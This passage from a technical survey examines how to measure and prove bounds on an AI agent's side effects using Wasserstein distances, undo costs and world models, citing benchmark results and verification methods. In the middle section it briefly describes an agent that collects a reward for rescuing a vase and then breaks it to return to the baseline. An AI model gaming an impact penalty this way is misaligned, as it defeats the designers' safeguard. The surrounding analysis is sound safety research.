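where ‖x − y‖₁ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. Moving a cell by 1 step costs 0.20, by 5 steps 0.76 and by 10 steps 0.96. The cost never exceeds 1, and adding or removing a cell costs exactly 1, so destroying a cell counts about as much as carrying it across the board. Shifting a two-by-two block sideways by one step costs 0.76, and destroying it costs 4.

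Sampling adds noise to the score. Two untouched copies of a deterministic world score exactly 0, but two untouched copies of a random one score about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. With 50 such cells, the noise is about 5, which is more than destroying a block adds to the score. The noise shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states. The official safety score is less affected because it counts only green cells, most of which stay still unless disturbed.

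The score is a Wasserstein distance over positions on the grid, whereas the impact bound needs one over states of the whole board. It therefore covers fewer rewards. We can treat adding and removing density as moving it from and to a store at distance 1 from every location. Duality then shows that the score is the largest change in expectation over rewards of the form

$$R(s) = \sum_{x \text{ green in } s} f(x),$$

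where f lies between −1 and 1 and differs between two locations by at most the cost of moving between them. Such a reward adds up the green cells one by one, so it cannot depend on how they combine. Suppose two cells are alive together half the time and dead together the other half, and the agent changes the world so that exactly one of them is alive at any moment. Each cell has density 1/2 before and after, and the score is 0. But someone whose reward is 1 when both cells are alive loses 0.5. If the distance between two boards is the number of cells in which they differ, W₁ between the state distributions is 1.

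### What researchers found with the score

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents on the task reward alone. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, and then stopped falling while performance kept improving. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) examined this pattern more closely in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. They divided the side-effect score by the number of green cells in the untouched world, so 0 means no disturbance and 1 means the agent destroyed everything. The score can exceed 1 if the agent causes new green cells to grow. They tested two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, on 13,000 episodes each.

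| Agent | Share of levels passed | Side effect score |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million training steps | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| PPO, 30 million | 0.71 | 0.24 |

More training made DQN much more capable but no safer. For PPO, side effects were worst in episodes with middling rewards. Burden and colleagues suggest that in these episodes the agent was only partly competent at the task.

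*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* used the score to test attainable utility preservation. On the four tasks, the method caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as many side effects as ordinary PPO. The paper says that minimising the score preserves the value of the true reward by construction, because the true reward includes people's preferences about green patterns. This holds for static patterns when the score is 0. When the score is above 0, it limits the loss only for rewards that are sums over individual cells.

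A public leaderboard later combined side effects and performance into one score. According to Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, the formula is 75 times the reward, plus up to 25 points for speed, minus 200 times the side effects. An increase of 0.1 in side effects lowers the score by 20 points, as much as losing 27% of the maximum reward. The factor of 200 sets how heavily side effects count against the task, and like the weight of the vase, it comes from a person's judgement.

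### Distances measured in steps

Letting the world run for 1,000 steps removes damage that heals by itself, such as a gap that a chaotic pattern soon fills, but it does not show which damage people could repair. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* points out that a penalty on state changes does not distinguish moving a box from wedging it irreversibly in a corner.

The number of steps needed to get from one state to another makes this distinction. Durugkar, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control*, argue that straight-line distance may be unsuitable for reinforcement learning because it ignores how an agent can move. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can be centimetres apart but a long walk from each other. They used a Wasserstein distance based on steps to reward an agent for getting as far as possible from where it started, which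 is the opposite of using it for safety. In a world of four connected rooms, their agent learned to travel deep into the neighbouring rooms, while an agent trained only to make its behaviours distinguishable learned to go to the corners of the starting room.

A step count need not be symmetric, because breaking a vase takes one step and repairing it may take many or be impossible. It still obeys the triangle inequality because, as *A space of goals* (2021) argues, the shortest route between two states can't be longer than a route through a third. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ in the two directions is called a quasimetric.

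Step counts also make it easier to check a witness reward. If the reward rises by at most 1 on every possible step, it rises by at most n over any route of n steps. In a deterministic world, a verifier therefore only has to check single steps, not every pair of states.

In large worlds, the distances have to be learned. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) trains a neural network that always satisfies the triangle inequality to place states as far apart as possible, while keeping the distance across each observed step no larger than the cost of that step. The paper compares this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the objects stop when the shortest chain is taut. At the optimum, the learned distance between two states equals the cost of the lowest-cost route between them.

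An undertrained network gives distances that are too small and an impact that is too low, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety check. This happens because any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and all the single-step limits is at most the length of the shortest route. Individual distances can also come out too large, because the training objective, as *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, constrains only the average squared violation of the single-step limits.

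An actual route is safer evidence. If someone finds a 12-step route from y to x, the distance is at most 12, even if a shorter route exists. A certificate could consist of a coupling and, for each pair of states in it, a route that the verifier can follow in the world model.

### The cost of undoing a change

People care more about what they lose than about what they gain, and a one-way distance can measure losses alone. Let c(y, x) be the cost of getting from state y to state x, with c(x, x) = 0 and c(y, x) ≤ c(y, z) + c(z, x). Consider every function V of the state that satisfies

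$$V(x) - V(y) \le c(y, x) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

If y can be turned into x at cost c(y, x), then being in y when one could have been in x loses at most that cost. With the agent's state distribution P and the baseline's Q, the worst loss is

$$\sup_V \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[V] - \mathbb{E}_P[V]\big) = \inf_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{(y,x)\sim\pi}\,[c(y, x)],$$

where each coupling π pairs a state y from P with a state x from Q. The right side is the cost of moving the agent's distribution back to the baseline.

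The proof of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality carries over with c in place of d. For any coupling, the expected loss is the average of V(x) − V(y), which is at most the average of c(y, x). On a finite state space, a function whose loss equals the lowest transport cost again comes from the dual linear program:

$$V(x) = \min_j\,[\,c(y_j, x) - f_j\,].$$

Here f_j is the optimal value of the dual variable for probability that leaves state y_j. The earlier argument uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that the distance from a state to itself is zero, so it also holds when the distance is not symmetric.

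Attainable utility fits into this class without any assumption that rewards are Lipschitz. Suppose people can get from y back to x with certainty in k steps, and let R be any reward with values between 0 and 1. Someone in y can spend k steps going to x, earning at least 0 on the way, and then do as well as anyone who starts there. So the attainable utility V*_R(y) is at least γᵏ V*_R(x). Since attainable utility never exceeds 1/(1 − γ),

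$$V^*_R(x) - V^*_R(y) \le \frac{1 - \gamma^k}{1 - \gamma}.$$

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves a two-way version of the bound, in which k is the larger of the two travel times. Bounding losses alone requires only the travel time back. The right side of the bound obeys the triangle inequality because it is a concave function of k that is zero at k = 0. It can therefore serve as c(y, x), and the transport cost back to the baseline then bounds the loss of attainable utility for every reward between 0 and 1, including rewards with thresholds.

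With γ = 0.99 and a box that people can push 1 metre per step, the two plans come out as follows.

| Change | Steps to undo | Bound on lost attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Box pushed 3 metres | 3 | 2.97 |
| Vase broken, identical one available in 10 steps | 10 | 9.6 |
| Vase broken, no replacement | Never | 100 |

The penalty for the vase now follows from what people can do about it, without anyone having to choose a weight. The same distance gives 100 for knocking the key from the earlier example into the drain, but only 1 for taking it off its hook.

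The steps must be ones people can take after the agent stops. A capable agent might be able to repair almost anything quickly, but that doesn't help if it is no longer running or has no reason to make repairs. The bound also assumes someone takes the steps. If a robot leaves a gate open, closing it takes one step, so the distance is 1, but the sheep may escape before anyone notices.

One-way costs reduce a bad incentive that symmetric distances create. *Worrying about the Vase*, an online post about an earlier impact measure, quotes Krakovna's example of an agent that receives a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have broken. A symmetric distance penalizes rescuing the vase as much as breaking it, so the agent may collect the reward and then break the vase to return to the baseline. The one-way cost of the rescue is at most 1, since anyone can return to the baseline by breaking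 the vase.

### Irreversible changes need a cap

Without discounting, the number of steps needed to undo an irreversible change is infinite. If the agent has any chance of causing one that would not have happened anyway, the transport cost is infinite too, so a robot with a one in a million chance of breaking the vase is rated as badly as one that is certain to break it. Replacing c with min(c, C) for some cap C fixes this. The capped distance still satisfies the triangle inequality, and it restricts the class to functions whose values at any two states differ by at most C. In the discounted version the cap is 1/(1 − γ), the largest discounted total possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a one in a million chance of breaking an irreplaceable vase then adds 0.0001 to the transport cost.

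The cap makes every irreversible change equally bad. Breaking the vase carries a penalty of 100, and so does burning down the house, because the class includes a reward that depends entirely on the vase. Once the agent has made one irreversible change, further damage adds no penalty. An article from the Future of Life Institute makes this criticism of rewarding agents for keeping their starting state reachable. If the task is to make an omelette, the agent has to break eggs, after which it has no reason to avoid other irreversible actions. The designer can cap the penalty for each feature separately and add the results, so that breaking both the eggs and the vase carries a penalty of 200, but then someone has to list the features and set a cap for each.

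The result also depends on how closely people have to restore the baseline. Nobody can put every air molecule in a room back in place. If the state includes such details, almost every change is irreversible, and the transport cost is the cap times the total variation distance. That distance is close to its maximum for almost anything a robot does. One solution is to let people repair the world only partly, from y to some state z near x. The total is then the repair cost c(y, z) plus the ordinary distance d(z, x) for the difference that remains. Minimizing the total over all sequences of repairs and tolerated differences defines a new one-way distance, in which displaced air counts for almost nothing and a lost key still counts for a lot.

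### One-sided penalties in robustness logics

Engineers who verify cyber-physical systems, meaning software that controls physical equipment, already use one-way Wasserstein distances. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2022), in *RobTL*, introduce a logic for stating how far a disturbance may push a system from its normal behaviour. In their example, an attacker makes an engine's temperature readings too low, which delays cooling and puts stress on the engine. A penalty function ρ gives each state a number from 0 to 1 for how far it is from what the designer wants, and the distance from state x to state y is

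$$m_\rho(x, y) = \max\big(\rho(y) - \rho(x),\, 0\big).$$

The Wasserstein distance built on m_ρ measures how much worse the disturbed system is at each time step, and a formula in the logic compares that distance with a threshold. An impact limit would treat the agent as the disturbance.

Under the one-way distance, improvements in some cases do not offset deterioration in others. If the penalty is always 0.5 without the disturbance, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 with it, the average penalty is unchanged. The one-way distance is still 0.25, because half of the probability has to move up by 0.5.

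Since only the penalty ρ matters, the distance can be computed quickly in one dimension. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, estimate it from N samples in time proportional to N log N, about the time needed to sort them. But this distance protects only a narrow class of rewards, those that never rise when ρ rises and fall no faster than ρ rises. It therefore protects people who agree about which states are worse and disagree only about how much worse. An engineer can write down such a ranking for the stress on an engine, but a household robot would need many penalty functions, each written by someone who had foreseen the problem.

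### Do reversibility grades supply the costs?

Two schemes from 2026 grade how easily people can undo the actions of AI agents that use software tools. These grades could help set distances based on how hard an action is to undo, but neither scheme provides numbers that a transport calculation can use directly.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes: R0 (no effect), R1 (exactly restorable), R2 (compensable), R3 (hard to recover) and R4 (irreversible). Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, 115 of them as R4. The classes only rank tool calls by reversibility, without measuring it. For example, R2 requires that the cost of compensation be bounded and knowable, but the label does not include that cost. The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI, 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, 67 put the tool in a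 less reversible class and 6 put it in a more reversible one.

Their experiments show that an undo cost has to include the work of preserving changes other people made after the agent acted. In all four tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed another paragraph, and restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. Restoring the copy brings back the starting state, but the inaction baseline is the file as it would be now if the agent had done nothing, which includes the colleague's changes. A cost based on restoring the saved copy would therefore make the agent's edit look easier to undo than it is.

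Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, come closer to a numerical distance. Their program searches for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse a proposed action, gives each call a score between 0 and 1 from hand-set weights, and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.80. If cancelling a booking scores 0.9 because of a fee, then cancelling ten bookings also scores 0.9, although the total fee is ten times as high. Using 1 minus the lowest score as a distance would satisfy the triangle inequality, but the resulting guarantee would cover only people who mind paying ten fees no more than paying one. Kang and colleagues also describe the reversing sequence as a hypothesis, not a proof that recovery will work.

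The sequences may be more useful than the scores. A designer could assign each call a penalty, in the same units as the reward, and add up the penalties. If a verifier confirmed in the world model that the sequence restores the baseline, the total would be a valid upper bound on the undo cost.

### The objection that world state is the wrong basis

Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, came to reject measuring impact by differences between states. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argues that people find an event impactful when it changes their ability to get what they want. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but matter to no one. Losing one's keys matters, though it changes very little in the world. A $20,000 bonus feels equally significant to people with quite different beliefs about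 what the world is made of. Turner accepts that an event must physically change something to have an impact, but denies that we can learn much about the impact from the size of that change.

This objection is strong against distances based on a convenient description of the states. Straight-line distance between lists of coordinates changes if we record positions on a different scale, and an impact measure should not depend on such choices. The problem comes from the distance we choose, since W₁ stays the same if we relabel the states and keep the distance between each pair. Step counts avoid more of this problem, because the number of actions needed to get from one state to another does not depend on how the states are labeled, though it does depend on how much detail they contain, as in the air molecules example.

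One commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argued that a useful agent's model of the world already gives little weight to displaced air and a lot to people, so it already provides a suitable distance. This is doubtful. The agent's model reflects what matters for its task, and side effects arise because the task leaves out things that matter to others. For example, a robot may represent a vase only as an obstacle. Another commenter pointed out that changes in state seem easier to calculate than changes in people's ability to get what they want, because calculating the latter requires knowledge of human values.

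A better reply is that the ground metric can measure how hard it is to reach one state from another. Distances based on how hard a change is to undo do this, as do the earlier distances built from the world's dynamics, which are related to bisimulation metrics. A lost key then counts heavily although it has moved only a few centimetres. But nobody can put the stars back, so rearranging them still counts as the maximum distance the cap allows. This is correct for the class of all rewards between 0 and 1, because some reward in that class depends only on the positions of those stars. The designer can make the change count for nothing only by treating all arrangements of unreachable stars as one state, which excludes anyone who cares about them. Turner's objection therefore applies to the choice of reward class as well as to the distance, because a guarantee for every possible interest has to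 count changes that no actual person minds.

A designer who doesn't trust any single metric can use several. Armstrong and Levinstein consider comparing the worlds with and without the AI through general features of their probability distributions, such as means, variances and peaks. These features depend on how the distance between worlds is defined, so they want the features to be very similar under a wide variety of natural metrics. The corresponding impact limit requires W₁ to be small under each of the metrics d₁, …, d_m. This bounds the change in expected value of every reward that is 1-Lipschitz under at least one of them.

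Separate checks can still miss changes that involve several features together. An example is the two cells that were alive together half the time until the agent made exactly one of them alive at any moment. If d₁ registers only the first cell and d₂ only the second, W₁ is zero under each metric but 1 under d₁ + d₂. Each check can use a different coupling, and no single coupling gives a small expected distance under both metrics. A verifier should therefore look for one coupling with a small expected distance under the sum of the metrics. That expected distance is an upper bound on W₁ under every metric in the sum, and it also covers rewards that depend on several features at once.

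## Proving a bound from a model of the world

Once someone has chosen the ground metric, a verifier must use the world model to prove that W₁(P_t, Q_t) stays within the limit at every time t the guarantee covers. In a small model, the verifier can calculate both distributions and compare them. In a larger one, it has to reason from single steps or from approximations whose error it can bound.

### A finite model with known probabilities

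Suppose the model has n states. Let T_A(y | x) be the probability that one step with the agent leads from x to y, and T_B(y | x) the probability that one baseline step does. Starting from the same distribution P₀ = Q₀, the verifier calculates

$$P_{t+1}(y) = \sum_x P_t(x)\, T_A(y \mid x), \qquad Q_{t+1}(y) = \sum_x Q_t(x)\, T_B(y \mid x).$$

For n states, the transport linear program between P_t and Q_t has n² unknowns and 2n equations. With 1,000 states, it has a million unknowns and 2,000 equations, and a guarantee over 50 steps requires solving 50 such programs. The verifier doesn't have to trust the software that solves them. It repeats the multiplications that give P_t and Q_t, then checks that each returned coupling has no negative entries, that its row and column sums match P_t and Q_t, and that its expected distance is correct.

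Solvers round their numbers, so the row and column totals are usually slightly wrong. The verifier can lower entries until no row or column exceeds its required total. If this leaves a probability r unassigned, it can be moved a distance of at most D, the largest distance between two states. So W₁ is at most the sum of each remaining entry times its distance, plus rD. In a room 10 metres across, a leftover of one in a billion adds 10 nanometres to the bound.

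This method stops working when there are too many states to list. Thirty objects that can each be in ten places already have 10³⁰ arrangements.

### Adding up single steps

A bound on single steps avoids calculating P_t and Q_t. It needs two numbers. K is the Lipschitz constant of the baseline dynamics, so one baseline step from two states at distance d(x, y) leads to distributions at most K · d(x, y) apart. The other number, δ, is the largest difference the agent makes in one step:

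$$\delta = \sup_s W_1\big(T_A(\cdot \mid s),\, T_B(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Let the agent's world be in state y and the baseline world in state x. By the triangle inequality,

$$\begin{aligned}
W_1\big(T_A(\cdot \mid y), T_B(\cdot \mid x)\big) &\le W_1\big(T_A(\cdot \mid y), T_B(\cdot \mid y)\big) + W_1\big(T_B(\cdot \mid y), T_B(\cdot \mid x)\big) \\
&\le \delta + K\, d(x, y).
\end{aligned}$$

Now draw x and y from the best coupling of Q_t and P_t, and couple the next states as well as possible for each pair. The result is a coupling of Q_{t+1} and P_{t+1}. Writing W(t) for W₁(P_t, Q_t), its cost gives

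$$W(t+1) \le K\, W(t) + \delta.$$

Since W(0) = 0, applying this repeatedly gives W(t) ≤ δ(1 + K + … + K^{t−1}). If K is below 1, this bound never exceeds δ/(1 − K).

Suppose a ball in a shallow bowl rolls a tenth of the way to the centre at each step, so K = 0.9. On a dome, it rolls outward, with K = 1.1. A robot shifts the ball an extra 0.1 metres per step.

| K | Bound after 10 steps | After 50 steps | Long run | Largest δ that keeps the bound at 1 for 50 steps |
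|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | No limit | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 116 | No limit | 0.00086 |

In the bowl, old shifts fade as fast as the robot adds new ones. On the dome, each shift keeps growing, so to keep the ball within a metre for 50 steps, the robot can move it less than a millimetre at a time.

*Perturbations of Markov Chains* (Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz, 2024) proves this bound for K below 1, to measure the error from replacing an exact random process with a simulation that takes less computation. It notes that the exact and approximate processes can swap roles, so K may belong to either. Asadi and colleagues prove a version for any K and use the smaller of the two constants. For an impact bound, the baseline's constant is usually more convenient because it doesn't depend on the agent. The agent then affects the bound only through δ, and the proof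 still works if its policy depends on everything it has seen so far. A verifier who knows that every action available to the agent has a one-step effect of at most δ doesn't need to inspect the agent.

### Why the recursive bound can be too large

The bound is exact for the ball, because the shifts all add up in the same direction. In other cases it can be much too large, since K comes from the worst pair of states and δ from the worst single state. In an example from Rudolf and colleagues, a box stands at one of two marks, and at each step people move it to the other mark with probability q. With the robot around, they always miss the first mark by a distance e, on the side away from the second. The true long-run distance is e/2, since the box is at the first mark half the time. The recursive bound gives e/2 for q = 1/2, but 1.5e for q = 1/4. *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein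 distance* (2015) makes such bounds more flexible by weighting the one-step differences, so that a large difference counts for less in states the altered process rarely visits.

The recursion also ignores cancellation. When objects stay where they are put, K = 1. If a robot in such a world carries a box a metre away and then back, the bound is 2 metres, but the true distance at the end is zero.

Walls and obstacles can raise K. Asadi and colleagues describe a small grid where two neighbouring positions become two steps apart when an obstacle blocks only one of them, which gives K = 2. Fan and Ramadge mention a push to a robot's leg that makes it fall. Such growth often stops once the gap is large, and a single constant can't express that. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, replace K · d(x, y)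 by F(d(x, y)), where F is any concave function that never decreases. For a concave F, the average of F(d) is at most F of the average distance, so the recursion becomes

$$W(t+1) \le F(W(t)) + \delta.$$

Suppose the bowl has a bump in the middle. Balls near the top of the bump roll apart, but balls far apart come closer together. With F(x) = min(1.1x, 0.9x + 0.2) and δ = 0.1, the bound tends to 3 metres. Using K = 1.1 at every distance would give a bound of 116 metres after 50 steps.

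A different ground metric can also reduce K. Suppose an object's position x becomes 0.9x + v at each step, and its velocity v becomes 0.9v. If the distance is the gap in position plus the gap in velocity, K is 1.9, and shifting the position by 0.1 per step gives a bound of about 10 trillion after 50 steps. Multiplying the velocity gap by 20 in the distance lowers K to 0.95, and the bound then never exceeds 2. Since the new distance is never smaller than the old one, 2 is a valid bound for the old one too. The designer can therefore keep the metric that expresses the rewards while the verifier uses another for the proof.

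Bozkurt and colleagues call Lipschitz dynamics a standard assumption, and *Deep SPI* (2025) assumes Lipschitz constants for its learned world model. A certificate needs a proof that such constants hold. In Euclidean space, the verifier can bound how fast the gap between infinitesimally close states grows, then add up the growth along the line between any two states. *Wasserstein Contraction of Stochastic Systems on Manifolds* (Wu, 2026) extends this method to systems with continuous random disturbances.

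### The same random events in both worlds

Many world models calculate the next state from the current state and a random input w_t, such as a gust of wind or a customer's arrival. The next state is X_{t+1} = f_A(X_t, w_t) with the agent and Y_{t+1} = f_B(Y_t, w_t) under the baseline. Using the same w_t in both gives a coupling of P_t and Q_t, because each world, viewed alone, still has inputs with the right probabilities. The expected distance between X_t and Y_t is then an upper bound on W₁.

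For the ball in the bowl, let w_t be a gust that moves it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the same gusts hit both balls, they cancel out in the difference between the positions, so the expected distance is exactly zero for a robot that does nothing. If the gusts are independent, the expected distance for the same robot is about 0.26 metres in the long run, even though the robot has no effect. Wu notes that earlier bounds based on independent noise contain a leftover term of this kind.

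The cancellation generally fails when the effect of the noise depends on the state. Suppose a gust w moves a ball by +w when a door is open and by −w when it is shut, and gusts in either direction are equally likely. The same gust then drives the balls in an open-door world and a shut-door world apart by 2|w|, although both balls have the same distribution of moves. Pairing w in one world with −w in the other removes the difference. Wu's more general method rotates the noise in one world relative to the other, with a rotation that can be chosen for each state and direction.

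*Wasserstein contraction for the stochastic Morris-Lecar neuron model* (2023) gives a complete proof that applies the same random noise to two copies of a model neuron. The proof tracks a weighted sum of the squared differences between the copies in each of their two state variables. Under a condition on the neuron's parameters, the weight can be chosen so that this sum shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the strength of the noise.

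Programs that simulate a world can be verified in a similar way. *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (2017) introduced a logic that builds a coupling of two runs one instruction at a time. Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity*, turn this idea into rules for calculating an upper bound on W₁ backwards from the end of the program. Wherever the program draws a random number, the proof may choose any coupling of the two draws. For a loop, it needs an invariant, which is a function of the two states whose expected value doesn't rise from one pass to the next. With T steps in total, the recursive bound corresponds to the invariant

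$$I_t(x, y) = K^{T-t} d(x, y) + \delta\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{T-t-1}).$$

After one more step, the expected distance is at most K · d(x, y) + δ, so the expected value of I_{t+1} is at most I_t. At time T, the invariant I_T equals the distance.

Building a coupling step by step can lose accuracy even if every step uses the best available pairing. Aguirre and colleagues give an example, restated here with a lamp and a blind. In one world, people toss a coin to set the lamp, then toss another to set the blind. In the other world, they set the blind first. The final distributions are identical, so W₁ is zero. But when people in the first world toss for the blind, people in the second have already set theirs and are tossing for the lamp. If the distance is 1 whenever the lamps or the blinds differ, the best step-by-step bound is 1/2. An exact proof would pair the first toss in one world with the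 second toss in the other.

The basic rules also give an infinite bound when the two runs take different branches of the program, because one branch might never finish. An agent will often make the runs take different branches, for example by opening a door that would otherwise have stayed shut. Aguirre and colleagues add rules for some of these cases. If both runs always finish and no distance exceeds D, the verifier can use D instead of infinity when the runs take different branches.

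### Replacing a distribution by finitely many points

Another approach is to approximate the distributions and track the error. This is useful for continuous states, where a formula for P_t rarely exists. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that repeats four steps.

1. Choose a finite set of points c₁, …, c_N and move all probability to its nearest point. The cost of this move is the exact Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. If a position is uniform over 1 metre and the points are the centres of ten equal intervals, the average move is 2.5 centimetres.
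2. Bound how far apart the dynamics f can carry a true state and the point that stands for it.
3. Apply f to each point. This is a short calculation, and the points keep their probabilities.
4. Use the resulting distribution as the start of the next step, and carry the error bound forward.

If the dynamics are random, each point combines a state and a random input. Some error remains after every step, so the method has to cover every distribution within the current error bound of the approximation.

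The simplest choice in the second step is the global Lipschitz constant L_f, the steepest slope of f anywhere. If θ_t is the error so far and replacing the distribution with points adds at most ε, the next error is at most L_f(θ_t + ε). Over repeated steps, this bound tends to εL_f/(1 − L_f) when L_f is below 1 and grows without limit when L_f is above 1.

The refined bound allows a different slope for each point. For each c_k, it uses numbers α_k and β_k that satisfy

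$$\lVert f(x) - f(c_k) \rVert^2 \le \alpha_k \lVert x - c_k \rVert^2 + \beta_k \quad \text{for every state } x.$$

Here α_k is a squared slope and β_k a fixed allowance. Writing p_k for the probability at c_k, the error follows

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sqrt{\,\alpha_{\max}\,(\theta_t + \varepsilon)^2 + \sum_k p_k \beta_k\,}.$$

The allowance helps where f is steep but the probability is low, because β_k is weighted by p_k, whereas one large α_k affects the whole sum. Figueiredo and colleagues' algorithm starts with β_k = 0 for every point. It then goes through the points from the steepest down, replacing each slope with a fixed allowance for as long as this lowers the bound. When the starting distribution is known, a tighter version of the bound applies to the first step, and each inequality needs to hold only near its own point.

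These bounds are for the Wasserstein-2 distance, the square root of the smallest expected squared distance over all couplings. An average distance is never larger than the root mean square of the same distances, so the bounds also hold for W₁.

### Where the bounds explode and where they settle

Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method over 50 steps on three systems with 100 points each. Mountain Car is a standard control problem about a car in a valley. The quadruple tank is four connected water tanks, modeled here with linear equations. The third system repeatedly applies one layer of a neural network to a three-dimensional state. The last column shows the actual error, estimated from 500,000 simulated samples.

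| System | Global bound, 10 steps | Refined bound, 10 steps | Global bound, 50 steps | Refined bound, 50 steps | Simulated error, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 99 | 3.00 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Neural-network layer | 0.345 | 0.160 | 0.356 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Quadruple tank | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.077 |

For Mountain Car, the global bound roughly doubles at every step, while the refined bound levels off. For the tank, the two bounds are the same because the system is linear. It stretches distances equally everywhere, so there is no steep region to treat separately.

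The Mountain Car result is weaker than it looks. Before noise, the equations keep each coordinate within a range of about 1.7, so two states can be at most 2.4 apart. Even with an allowance for noise, this gives a better bound than 3.18. The refined bound levels off because the range is limited, and by then it gives no information about where the car is. The neural-network bound is more useful, although it is still 16 times the simulated error.

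The paper also includes a 10-dimensional neural-network layer, but only for a single step. The bound falls as the number of points rises, and approaches zero when the starting distribution is known exactly. But the layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other nine by 0.03 or less, so the result hardly depends on most of the dimensions and is not evidence that the method can handle ten dimensions that all matter.

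To bound an agent's impact, the verifier runs the method once with the agent and once under the baseline. This gives approximations P̂_t and Q̂_t with error bounds θ_t^A and θ_t^B, and

$$W_1(P_t, Q_t) \le \theta_t^A + W_1(\hat P_t, \hat Q_t) + \theta_t^B.$$

The middle term can be computed by solving a small linear program, with 10,000 unknowns for 100 points on each side. Unlike the recursive bound, it accounts for the agent's effects cancelling out. But the two errors stay in the bound whatever the agent does. If both worlds had the errors of the three-dimensional layer, even an agent that did nothing would get a bound of 0.32. The recursive bound is zero for such an agent, so the verifier should calculate both bounds and keep the smaller.

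The inputs to the model may be uncertain too. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) starts from sets of possible distributions for the initial state and the noise. It then calculates sets, centred on Gaussian mixtures, that are certain to contain the true state distributions at later times.

### When the model is wrong

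Everything so far bounds the distance between two distributions in the model. Write P*_t and Q*_t for the corresponding distributions in the real world. The triangle inequality adds one model error for the agent and one for the baseline:

$$W_1(P^*_t, Q^*_t) \le W_1(P^*_t, P_t) + W_1(P_t, Q_t) + W_1(Q_t, Q^*_t).$$

These errors accumulate over time. Suppose the model's one-step prediction from every state is within Δ_A of the truth with the agent and within Δ_B under the baseline. By the recursive argument, the errors after t steps are at most Δ_A(1 + K_A + … + K_A^{t−1}) and Δ_B(1 + K + … + K^{t−1}), where K_A is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with the agent.

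K_A may be hard to bound if the agent is a neural network that reacts sharply to small changes. We can avoid it by adding the model errors inside each step. Let T*_A and T*_B be the real transition probabilities. To compare a real step with the agent from y and a real baseline step from x, pass through the model:

$$\begin{aligned}
W_1\big(T^*_A(\cdot \mid y), T^*_B(\cdot \mid x)\big) &\le W_1\big(T^*_A(\cdot \mid y), T_A(\cdot \mid y)\big) + W_1\big(T_A(\cdot \mid y), T_B(\cdot \mid x)\big) \\
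&\quad + W_1\big(T_B(\cdot \mid x), T^*_B(\cdot \mid x)\big) \\
&\le \Delta_A + \delta + K\, d(x, y) + \Delta_B.
\end{aligned}$$

So the recursion holds for the real world with δ + Δ_A + Δ_B in place of δ, and it requires only the modelled baseline's Lipschitz constant. If each model error is 0.02 metres in the ball example, the long-run bound in the bowl rises from 1 to 1.4 metres, and the bound on the dome after 50 steps rises from 116 to 163 metres.

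In a finite model, the verifier may know only that each state's transition probabilities are within η of the truth in total variation distance. The one-step error is then at most Dη. If D = 10 metres and η = 0.001, Dη is 1 centimetre. With K = 1, the two errors then add a metre to the bound after 50 steps.

This method counts the model's errors twice, even when they cancel. For example, a model with the wrong friction is wrong in the same way in both worlds. A robot that does nothing has no impact, but with errors of 0.02 and K = 0.9 its bound is 0.4 metres. A tighter proof would bound the agent's one-step effect in the real world directly, but it would need the Lipschitz constant of the real baseline.

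Bounds on model error usually come from data. *Look Back* (2026), a paper on counterfactual world models, proves that the expected squared W₁ error of a model fitted by maximum likelihood falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, and that no method can beat this rate in the worst case. Reducing the W₁ error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as much data. But the recursion requires an error bound that holds in every state the worlds may reach, and the expected error can be small even when the error in some states is large.

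*SPiDR* (2025), which concerns safe transfer from simulation to the real world, gives a bound on the W₁ error at a given state and action that holds with a chosen probability. The bound depends on how much a set of simulators disagree. It also includes terms that shrink with more samples and a term for mismatch that more samples can't remove. If all the simulators leave out the same thing, they may agree closely and still be wrong.

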